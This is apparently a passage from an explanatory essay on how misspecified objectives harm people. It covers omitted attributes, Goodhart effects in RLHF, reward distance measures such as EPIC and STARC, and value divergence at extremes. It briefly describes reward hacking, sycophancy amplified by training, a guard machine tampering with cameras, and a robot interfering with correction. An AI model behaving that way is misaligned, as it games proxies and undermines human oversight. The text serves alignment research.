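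$$L = \sum w_i \ln(100w_i) - \sum w_i \ln(100v_i) = \sum w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{v_i}$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In betting theory, if horses win with probabilities $w_i$ and a gambler splits his money among them according to mistaken probabilities $v_i$, then $L$ is how far the growth rate of his wealth falls short of the best possible rate.

The loss is easier to interpret as a share of the budget. Multiplying all spending by $k$ adds $\ln k$ to $V$, so a loss of $L$ is as bad for Ana as having only a fraction $e^{-L}$ of the budget to spend herself. Ben's weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give a loss of about 0.025, which corresponds to a fraction of about 97.5 percent, so Ana would rather let Ben spend 100 units than spend 97 herself.

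Suppose the button machine spends a fifth of the budget on buttons and divides the rest in Ana's proportions. Each good gets 80 percent of what she would have spent on it, so the town keeps 80 percent of the value. In this model, the share of value lost to an invented concern equals the share of the budget spent on it.

The machine that omits friendship splits the budget between health and beauty. If 0.01 units go to friendship by accident, the town keeps about 26 percent, and if only 0.0001 units do, it keeps about 10 percent. The loss grows without limit as the amount approaches zero.

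Misweighting concerns can still be worse than omitting one. A machine with weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96 has all of Ana's concerns but keeps only 12 percent, less than the machine that omits friendship and produces 0.01 units of it by accident. Omission differs from misweighting because no weight guarantees friendship a minimum.

The unlimited loss also depends on the logarithm, which makes a complete lack of friendship infinitely bad. Replacing each $\ln x$ with $\ln(1+x)$ keeps the diminishing returns but makes a missing good worth zero instead of minus infinity. With that change, a machine that spends nothing on friendship still keeps about 64 percent.

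### Constant returns

Without diminishing returns, $V = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$, and Ana gets a value of 50 by building only clinics. An optimizer with weights of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19 spends everything on gardens, which gives her a value of 30, or 40 percent less. The table compares the share of value kept with and without diminishing returns. In the logarithm column, an omitted good still gets 0.01 units by accident.

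| The optimizer's error | Kept with logarithms | Kept with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19 | 97% | 60% |
| A fifth of its weight on buttons | 80% | 100% |
| No weight on friendship | 26% | 100% |
| No weight on health | 2% | 60% |

With constant returns only the top concern matters. Omitting friendship costs nothing because Ana wasn't going to spend anything on it. Buttons cost nothing either until their weight exceeds that of health, at which point the machine spends the whole budget on them. The shape of value therefore matters as much as the type of error, and the two columns rank the errors differently. (The 40 percent loss doesn't contradict the bound on regret from small errors. The optimizer misjudges the all-garden budget by 11 points, so Ana could lose up to 22, and she loses 20.)

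Choosing a single answer from a list can produce the same kind of jump. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans considers a language model whose developers score each answer by a weighted sum of criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Strong enough training makes the model give the top-scoring answer nearly every time. A user with different weights loses something only if she would have put a different answer first. Gans's alternative is to keep a model that produces varied answers and apply the weights only when choosing among them.

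### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers omission more generally, without assuming logarithms or a particular set of weights. The world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot gets an objective that rewards only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until it approaches the highest score that resources allow.

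Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If a system that rewards only revenue still had some diversity above the minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it would not yet have reached its best state. They note that this alone needn't be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

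Their second theorem gives the condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that for every level of value $u$, however low, the states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. This means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any $u$, a low enough floor under one omitted attribute guarantees that the robot ends in a state worth $u$ or less.

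The proof extends the argument about leftovers. Among all the feasible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest score on the robot's objective. The robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$. Once the robot's score stays above that earlier maximum, the state's worth to people stays below $u$. The robot can make this trade only if the omitted attribute is still above its floor.

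Ana's town fits this model if each attribute is the logarithm of spending. Spending 0.01 units on friendship then counts as −4.6, and the attribute has no lower limit because spending can always move closer to zero. The friendless machine's unlimited loss is a special case of the theorem.

Omitting attributes does much less harm in the recommendation system that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use as their example. Total value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may total at most 100. The best outcome sets each at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality and nothing can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two drop to zero. The total falls to 14.1, a loss of about 29 percent. With three attributes in the objective the total would be 17.3, and with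 one it would be 10.

Lowering the floor doesn't make this example worse. The square of a negative number is positive, so negative diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them, contrary to the model's assumption that less of an attribute always uses fewer resources. Unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall very far and that keeps freeing resources as it falls. Community well-being could fall a long way, but whether each further decline would earn the company more advertising revenue is an empirical question.

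### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) disputes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition and argues that two others capture the failure of proxies better. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers only objectives with missing attributes. A designer might instead include everything people care about but combine it too simply.

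Cross and colleagues study machines whose objectives reward increases in every attribute people want more of, but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. Such a machine always moves toward the frontier, the set of outcomes where raising one attribute requires lowering another. They prove that when the feasible outcomes are bounded, such a machine can drive people's value down to a given level exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad for people. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

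The same result applies to the recommendation system. The worst point on its frontier has 10 units of revenue and nothing else. A machine that weights revenue at 100 and each of the other three attributes at 1 ends very close to that point, with a total of 10.3. Although it omits nothing, it does worse than the machine that omitted two attributes, which had a total of 14.1.

This is strong evidence that an optimizer can share all of a person's concerns and still be unsafe. But weights of 100 to 1 are far more lopsided than the difference between Ana and Ben. Cross and colleagues also find that an optimizer reaches the worst feasible outcome, rather than a bad point on the frontier, only when the set of possibilities is unusual.

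### Correcting the objective in time

An incomplete objective can be useful for a while. Suppose the recommendation system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. A system that rewards only the first two might raise them together while lowering the other two. The total would rise to 20 when all four reach 5, then fall to 14.1 if nobody intervened.

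As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose making the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain for people. But the robot would then have to protect many things that nobody has listed for it.

Their other remedy is for people to replace the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, since the only safe policy would then be to switch it off immediately. So they assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the rewarded ones. People can then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, benefit from a small change, and choose again. In the example, people would start by rewarding revenue and engagement quality and stop when all four attributes reach 5, where the sensitivities are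 equal.

Combining the remedies works even better. If the robot changes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and people keep updating which two those are, the process converges on the best feasible outcome. But people have to know the current sensitivities, and the robot must not change the world faster than they can react or interfere when they try to correct it.

Marklund and colleagues propose limiting capability instead. They measure an objective's quality by how many bits of information it carries about what people want, and don't distinguish wrong weights from missing concerns. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes can avoid catastrophe only if that objective carries an impractically large number of bits. An agent with the right amount of capability produces valuable outcomes from the same imperfect objective. Cross and colleagues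 likewise favour designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top tenth of their options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

### Rewards with a spurious part

The button machine spends a fixed share of the budget on something worthless. A language model with an invented concern can be less predictable, because how much it pursues the concern depends on which answers are available. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to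 one. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

Gans gives an example with three possible answers, in which the reward $r$ puts a weight of 0.6 on true acceptability $q$ and 0.4 on the spurious feature $s$.

| Answer | Original probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

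Before training, the reward looks like a reasonable guide, because it favours the good answer over the mediocre one and the rare answer hardly ever comes up. Average acceptability at this stage is 0.743. As $\lambda$ nears zero, the model gives the rare answer every time, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

| Penalty strength λ | How often the model gives the rare answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
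| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate training improves the model even though 40 percent of the weight in its reward is on something people don't want. Without the rare answer, even the strongest training would lead the model to choose the good answer, and the invented concern would do no harm. So the damage depends on whether some answer scores very high on the spurious feature.

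*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition under which this kind of training makes an unwanted trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, more common. This happens exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the exponential weight $e^{r/\lambda}$ among the original model's answers. As optimization strengthens, a few rare answers with extreme rewards can dominate that correlation and even reverse it, so a check under weak optimization may not predict what happens under strong optimization.

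### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the penalty for straying from the original model can protect people from a faulty reward. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. The answer depends on how often the error is extremely large. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. Stock-market returns have heavy tails, unlike people's heights.

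The penalty is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between the trained model's probabilities and the original model's. If a model's average reward is zero and training moves 1 percent of the probability to answers with a reward above 1,000, the average rises by about 10 or more. Moving a hundred-thousandth of the probability to answers with a reward above a million has a similar effect. The table shows the approximate penalty in each case.

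| Chance of a reward above t in the original model | Penalty for 1% above 1,000 | Penalty for 0.001% above a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 10 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the model can get the same increase in average reward for an ever smaller penalty by relying on rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some models then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original and producing no more true value than it. With light tails, a small penalty allows only a small increase in reward. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

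Selecting only answers above some score gives a similar contrast. If value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of any high score is true value, so a stricter threshold keeps finding better answers. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error, and as the threshold rises, the selected answers eventually become no better than average.

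In this result, optimizing the measure neither advances the true goal nor harms it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, optimizing the measure makes the true goal worse. They show that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on how the goal and the error are related. In one of its examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest, so maximizing the measure drives the goal towards zero.

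Optimizing a reward can fail even when its errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward that is correct on average at every level of quality but varies widely only for middling answers. A search for the highest scores then finds middling answers that the reward happens to overrate, because it scores excellent answers close to their true value.

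### From the models to real systems

All of these results assume that something optimizes a fixed objective very thoroughly. But developers revise their objectives, and a model trained with a reward may not pursue that reward after deployment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that every attribute competes with the others for resources, although some attributes support one another, as when the friendless machine funds football clubs for the sake of health.

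Kwa and colleagues checked their assumption of light tails by measuring the rewards from two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. But they think their other assumption, that error is independent of true value, probably fails in practice. They suspect this is why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimization, even though light tails should have prevented it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, lists the question of when optimizing a proxy stays safe among the field's most important open problems.

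The models also don't show how often training produces a harmful objective. Cross and colleagues prove that a machine like the one that misjudged a single outcome in a million can pass even strict tests, but they stress that such a machine may be unlikely. To estimate the odds, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective. They suggest assuming that simpler objectives are more likely, since there is evidence that trained networks tend to learn simple functions. But an objective that is short to write in one programming language may be long in another, so they would first have to find out what counts as simple for a real training process.

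## Measures of distance between sets of values

Grace expects learned values to stay close to human ones, which assumes that someone could measure how close they are. Researchers have proposed ways to measure the distance between people's values, and ways to compare the reward functions that developers use to train AI systems. Ana could use such a measure to check whether a machine's values are closer to hers than Ben's are.

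How far apart two sets of values are depends on the measure of distance. Suppose Ana weights health, beauty and friendship 50, 30 and 20, and Ben weights them 40, 40 and 20. A machine that gives friendship no weight but keeps Ana's ratio of health to beauty has weights of 62.5, 37.5 and 0.

| | Ben | Friendless machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Ana's weights | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Straight-line distance from Ana's weights | 14 | 25 |
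| Share of value kept when spending Ana's budget | 97.5% | 26% |

By correlation, the machine is nearer to Ana than Ben is, because it weights health well above beauty, as she does, while Ben weights them equally. By straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), Ben is nearer. The last row shows regret, assuming logarithmic returns and 0.01 units of friendship produced by accident. Regret is what Ana should care about if Ben or the machine is going to run her town, so it is a natural test of any proposed distance.

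### Distances between people and between countries

Psychologists often compare two people or two nations by correlating their value profiles, which are their lists of ratings. A simple formula turns a correlation $r$ into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when two profiles rise and fall together perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. Schwartz and Bardi's average correlation of 0.92 among 13 nations becomes a distance of 0.20. Chile's correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.32, and the correlation of 0.73 between African students and the worldwide pattern becomes 0.37.

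A distance based on correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the ratings, so someone who rates three values 6, 4 and 2 is at distance 0 from someone who rates them 3, 2 and 1. This is useful if the second person just avoids high numbers, but misleading if she cares half as much about each value.

In 2020 the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues introduced a measure of cultural distance that uses the whole spread of answers within each country instead of national averages. They adapted the fixation index, or $F_{ST}$, which geneticists use to measure how far two populations have diverged, and applied it to the World Values Survey. Questions take the place of locations in the genome, and answers take the place of gene variants. For a single question, the index is

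$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_S}{H_T}$$

Here $H_T$ is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and $H_S$ is the average chance for two people from the same country. Suppose 90 percent of Arlanders and 50 percent of Borlanders say religion is important to them. Two Arlanders disagree 18 percent of the time and two Borlanders 50 percent of the time, so $H_S$ is 0.34. In the combined population 70 percent say yes, so $H_T$ is 0.42 and the index is 0.19. For a yes-or-no question, the index equals the share of variance between the two countries.

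Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated every country's cultural distance from the United States, whose people dominate psychological research, and from China. They found that regions within the United States are relatively alike. They also found that cultural distance predicts various psychological outcomes, so the measure reflects real differences.

A single number can't show what two countries disagree about. Two countries could be equally far from Arland, one because of religion and the other because of how people raise children, and still be very unlike each other. If everyone in both countries says that friendship matters, $H_T$ is zero and the question adds nothing to the comparison. The index also doesn't account for whether the questions mean the same thing in both places.

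### Why subtracting rewards misleads

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that subtracting one reward function from another can give a large difference when the two lead to the same choices, and a small difference when they have opposite preferences. Suppose one machine scores a clinic, a garden and a car park at 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them at 300, 200 and 100. The straight-line distance between their scores is 370, yet they always make the same choices. If one machine's scores are instead 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the other's are the negatives of those numbers, the distance is only 0.07, but the option each machine ranks first is the one the other ranks last.

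Another approach is to train a system on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system will go to A, as the user wants, while A is available. If A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite.

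Rewards can also differ in ways that cancel out over time. Suppose a delivery robot discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 per step, so a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much. A programmer adds a bonus of 4.5 for entering a hallway that takes one step to cross, and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The penalty comes a step later, so it counts as 4.5 and cancels the bonus. The robot has no more reason to use the hallway than before. Researchers call such additions potential shaping.

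### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It needs no trained system, only the two reward functions. The calculation starts by replacing each reward with a standard version that is the same however anyone has shaped it:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

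$R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The capital letters stand for randomly chosen situations and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. A bonus for entering the hallway raises the first term, but the matching penalty for leaving it lowers the second by the same amount. The last term removes any constant added to all the rewards.

The next step is to correlate the two standardized rewards across a sample of possible moves, called the coverage distribution. The formula for $D$ turns this correlation into a distance between 0 and 1. In the example with A, B and C, scoring the user's preferences 2, 1 and 0 gives a correlation of 0.5 with the system's reward and a distance of 0.5, even though the system's behaviour looked perfect.

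Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other. The limit is looser if optimized behaviour often includes moves that are rare in the sample. Gans's language model with three possible answers is an example. A model answering a single question makes only one choice, so EPIC has no shaping to remove.

| How the researcher samples answers | Correlation of reward with acceptability | Distance |
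|---|---|---|
| As often as the untrained model gives them | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| All three equally often | 0 | 0.71 |

The rare answer makes up 2 percent of the first sample. Strong training makes it 50 times as common and the limit on regret 50 times looser.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which also standardize and rescale the rewards before measuring the distance between them. STARC differs by removing a second kind of irrelevant variation, in how rewards are divided among an action's possible results. If an action leads to one of two results with equal probability, a reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second has the same average as 5 for both. A system that maximizes average reward will make the same choices either way, as long as the odds stay the same.

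Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the standardized rewards, written as lists of numbers. The usual version divides each list by its length, so that scale no longer matters, and halves the straight-line distance between the results:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c_1}{\lVert c_1\rVert} - \frac{c_2}{\lVert c_2\rVert}\right\rVert$$

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all possible behaviour identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank it in opposite orders. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that rewards with a distance near 0.5 are roughly unrelated, or at right angles. But under the formula, rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart. The distance is exactly 0.5 when one of the rewards ranks all behaviour equally, because that reward has no direction to compare.

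### Bounding regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues argue that a useful distance should be small if, and only if, it is safe to optimize one reward instead of the other. They express this as two bounds:

$$L\,d \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U\,d$$

Regret here is a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable results. The worst case covers every switch from one way of behaving to another that the second reward rates at least as highly. $L$ and $U$ are positive constants that don't depend on which rewards are compared.

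Either bound is easy to meet alone. A measure that put every pair of differing rewards at distance 1 would satisfy the upper bound, since regret can't exceed the whole gap, but it would not distinguish trivial disagreements from total ones. Putting every pair at 0 would satisfy the lower bound but detect no disagreement at all. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance meets both bounds, and that any other distance that meets both can differ from STARC by at most constant factors.

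Ana's town illustrates the bounds. Suppose there are constant returns and the budget is always 100 units. Adding the same amount to every weight then changes nobody's choices, so it doesn't affect the STARC distance, which reduces to the distance based on correlation.

| | STARC distance from Ana | Worst-case regret for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.35 | 67% |
| Friendless machine | 0.15 | 27% |

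The machine is the safer choice here because it would build only clinics, as Ana would, while Ben might build only gardens. With diminishing returns, Ben is much the safer choice. So whether Ben's values or the machine's are closer to Ana's depends on what they can do with the budget.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise defines both bounds relative to a particular environment and discount factor. Two rewards at distance 0 under one discount factor can be far apart under another. If the robot in the hallway discounted each step by 0.8, the charge would count as only 4 and would no longer cancel the bonus.

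### Criticism of EPIC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC meets neither of their bounds. Its limit on regret depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the gap between the best and worst achievable results is tiny. A loss that is small relative to the size of the rewards could then be nearly everything Ana stood to gain. EPIC also counts differences that average out, such as the difference between an equal chance of 10 or 0 and a certain 5. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions that always lead to the same choices in an environment can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

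Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the environment out of their distance measure so that their upper bound on regret would hold in environments where nobody has tested the system. They also acknowledged that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the environment changed at random regardless of what an agent did, all behaviour would earn the same reward, and regret would be zero however much the two reward functions differed.

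Skalse and colleagues compared the measures by generating 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and calculating the regret for each pair. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. Measuring length differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, but one such change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052.

STARC was less precise in a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate it from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped version of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the exact opposite of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might reject a good reward.

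### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure, the angle between two rewards, to explain why optimizing a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. The paper represents each way of behaving as a point that records how often an agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction. Only the part of each reward that lies within the shape's dimensions affects the angle.

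Suppose a town's possible levels of health and friendship fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0), and people value the sum of the two. The town starts at (1, 1), with a total of 2. An optimizer gives health a weight of 1 and friendship a smaller weight. It moves straight to the edge of the region, then follows the edge to whichever corner scores highest by its own weights.

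| Optimizer's weight on friendship | Angle from people's values | Total on reaching the edge | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18° | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 28° | 5.2 | 4 |
| 0 | 45° | 4.7 | 4 |

If the angle is less than about 27 degrees, the optimizer ends at the corner people would choose. At larger angles, it ends at (4, 0), where there is no friendship. The weight of 0.3 leads to the same corner as a weight of zero.

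Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping the optimization early. If someone knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, a move is guaranteed to increase the true reward as long as that angle plus the angle between the move and the proxy is less than 90 degrees. In all three rows, the rule stops the optimizer at the edge. This prevents the loss in the last two rows but gives up the gain from 5.4 to 6 in the first.

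Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations with small grids, trees and random environments, and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. They generated the proxy rewards by blending the true reward with a random one, so the figure shows that the pattern is common among such proxies but doesn't estimate how often developers' own proxies fail.

### Distances between moral cases

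In a 2019 proposal for value alignment, the philosopher Martin Peterson instead used geometry to compare moral cases, such as two decisions about a risky technology. A short distance between two cases means that they are morally similar. Each moral principle has a paradigm case, to which it clearly applies, and a machine facing a new case would use the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. For example, if the new case is 2 units from the paradigm for fairness and 3 from the one for cost-benefit analysis, the machine would apply fairness.

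This approach has the advantage that nobody has to write down a utility function first. But a machine could place every case correctly on such a map without caring about fairness, just as it could define friendship without valuing it. The map therefore can't show whether Ana's values are closer to Ben's or to the machine's.

### Concerns that nobody measured

A distance based on survey answers can't reflect a concern that no question covers. Reward distances compare entire reward functions, but they can also miss an omission. In the earlier example of the machine that guards a building, if nothing in its training building can interfere with the cameras, a reward for real safety and a reward for reassuring pictures rank all behaviour identically, so the STARC distance between them is 0. The distance is no longer 0 in a building where the machine can tamper with the cameras.

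Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance in the environment where people will use the system. That would reveal the problem if researchers could sample what happens there, including the tampering. EPIC can count moves that are impossible in the training building, but a researcher still has to include tampering in the sample.

Both measures also need the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and trusting the largest group that agrees, since several methods are less likely to make the same mistake. But if all the methods learned from raters who saw only the camera pictures, the rewards could agree closely and all leave out whether the building was safe.

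## Thought experiments on human values pushed to extremes

If Ben shares Ana's values but weighs them differently, he spends her money nearly as well as she would when goods have diminishing returns. But he has few ways to go wrong in a town. Nobody can observe what would happen if his values controlled every resource within reach for millions of years, so writers have to imagine it. If that future would horrify everyone else, sharing a list of concerns protects people from one another much less than it seems to.

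### Agreement on familiar cases

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) points out that people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Correlated measures of happiness follow the same pattern. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when they ask about positive emotion.

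Suppose Petra and Kofi both learned the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. Petra's resulting idea of happiness was 70 percent satisfaction with life and 30 percent positive emotion, and Kofi's was the reverse.

| | Satisfaction | Emotion | Petra's score | Kofi's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich man | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Prisoner | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
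| Typical Finn | 8 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Typical Costa Rican | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Petra and Kofi share the same values but weigh them differently, and they could talk about happiness for years without noticing. The difference is fairly harmless. Suppose their scores for a large set of options follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. If Petra picks her favourite, Kofi gets on average 90 percent of the improvement over a typical option that he would have got by picking his own. That percentage is the same for a hundred options and for a trillion, so searching more options doesn't hurt him unless the correlation breaks down among unfamiliar ones.

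Alexander thinks moral theories diverge more seriously at the extremes than grip strength and arm strength do. Utilitarianism (the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible), religious morality and strict rule-following all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to the extreme, he says, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. A religious believer would find the rats abominable, not merely second best, whereas people with a very strong grip still have strong arms. Alexander therefore replaces the grip comparison with a map of the San Francisco area's trains, on which several lines share a track through the city and then end at opposite edges of the region.

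The image of arms and grips fits the disagreement between Petra and Kofi, who value the same two things, while the train map fits people who approve of the same acts for unrelated reasons. One commenter noticed that people in the happiness example could still "differ only in their weighting", but suspected a deeper problem. A person might care about the total happiness in the universe even though no such quantity exists, and adjusting her weights wouldn't show what she wants instead.

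Another commenter proposed the cautious rule of scoring each option under all the theories people use, on a common scale, and choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. If the rats score 100 for the utilitarian and −100 for the believer, the hymns score the reverse, and ordinary prosperity scores 10 for both, the rule picks prosperity. But the rule protects only the concerns that appear in at least one of the theories, and someone still has to choose the scale.

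### The utilitarian and the Christian

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) argues that differences in human values could create an existential risk from AI. People who agree about the present world might want very different things if they had much more power. AI may give some of them that power, and most other people might consider the result a catastrophe. In the paper's example, a utilitarian and a Christian both work to reduce poverty today. With enough control, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems that know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God.

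This looks like a dispute about priorities, but it probably involves missing concerns. A strict utilitarian gives no weight to knowledge or worship except as a means to well-being. He and the Christian agree about poverty in the way that Ana and the friendless machine agree about football clubs, because one policy happens to serve different ends. To check, someone could offer to give the pleasure-producing systems true beliefs about the world at no cost in pleasure. A utilitarian who cared about knowledge even slightly would accept, and a strict one would be indifferent. (Some of the disagreement may also be factual, since a utilitarian who came to believe in God might conclude that worship makes people happiest.)

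The example fits the idea that a future becomes unacceptable when its designer lacks a concern, rather than when he weighs it differently. But it counts against the idea that people differ only in how they weigh shared values. It suggests that they can lack one another's concerns, at least if they hold a simple moral theory and apply it without exception. Most people don't, and a utilitarian who also loves his children and hates being deceived might never build the pleasure-producing systems.

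### Reweightings that go badly

Some differences of weight alone could still be disastrous. Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximize pleasure minus suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. The two groups reason alike and read the same blogs, yet one would fill the universe with bliss and the other would prefer it empty. The strict negative view omits pleasure, but a milder version just gives suffering a larger weight, $k$:

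$$V = \text{pleasure} - k \times \text{suffering}$$

Suppose an agent can fill each galaxy in one of two ways.

| | Pleasure | Suffering | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap design | 100 | 5 | 95 | −50 |
| Careful design | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose two people care about pleasure and hate suffering, but differ in $k$, the weight they give suffering relative to pleasure. The one with $k = 1$ chooses the design that uses fewer resources and gains 5 points per galaxy. The one with $k = 30$ loses 140 points per galaxy under that design and would rather the galaxies stayed empty.

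*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) includes this trade-off in a long list of errors that could spoil a rich and free future. Another is giving later years too little weight. A footnote compares two views that agree on what makes any single year good, but one gives each year 2 percent less weight than the year before. In a variant of its example, a policy makes next year better by one unit and makes every year after the first two centuries worse by half a unit, for a million years. The discounter counts the loss as about 0.44 units, which is less than the gain, and approves. Someone who doesn't discount counts the loss as about 500,000 units. The discounter gives every year some weight, but a year a thousand years away gets less than two billionths of the weight of this one.

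Both are real reweightings, and they show that a positive weight is not always enough. But they involve constant returns and very lopsided weights, unlike the difference between Ana and Ben.

Other items on the list are harder to classify. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum $W$ of everyone's well-being. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some level $c$, so the value of $N$ lives is $W - cN$. On the total view, 1,000 beings with a well-being of 1 score 1,000, and ten beings with a well-being of 50 score 500. On a critical-level view with $c = 2$, the scores are −1,000 and 480. One could say that the number of lives has zero weight on the total view, or that both views value only well-being but use different thresholds for it.

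### Fragility between people

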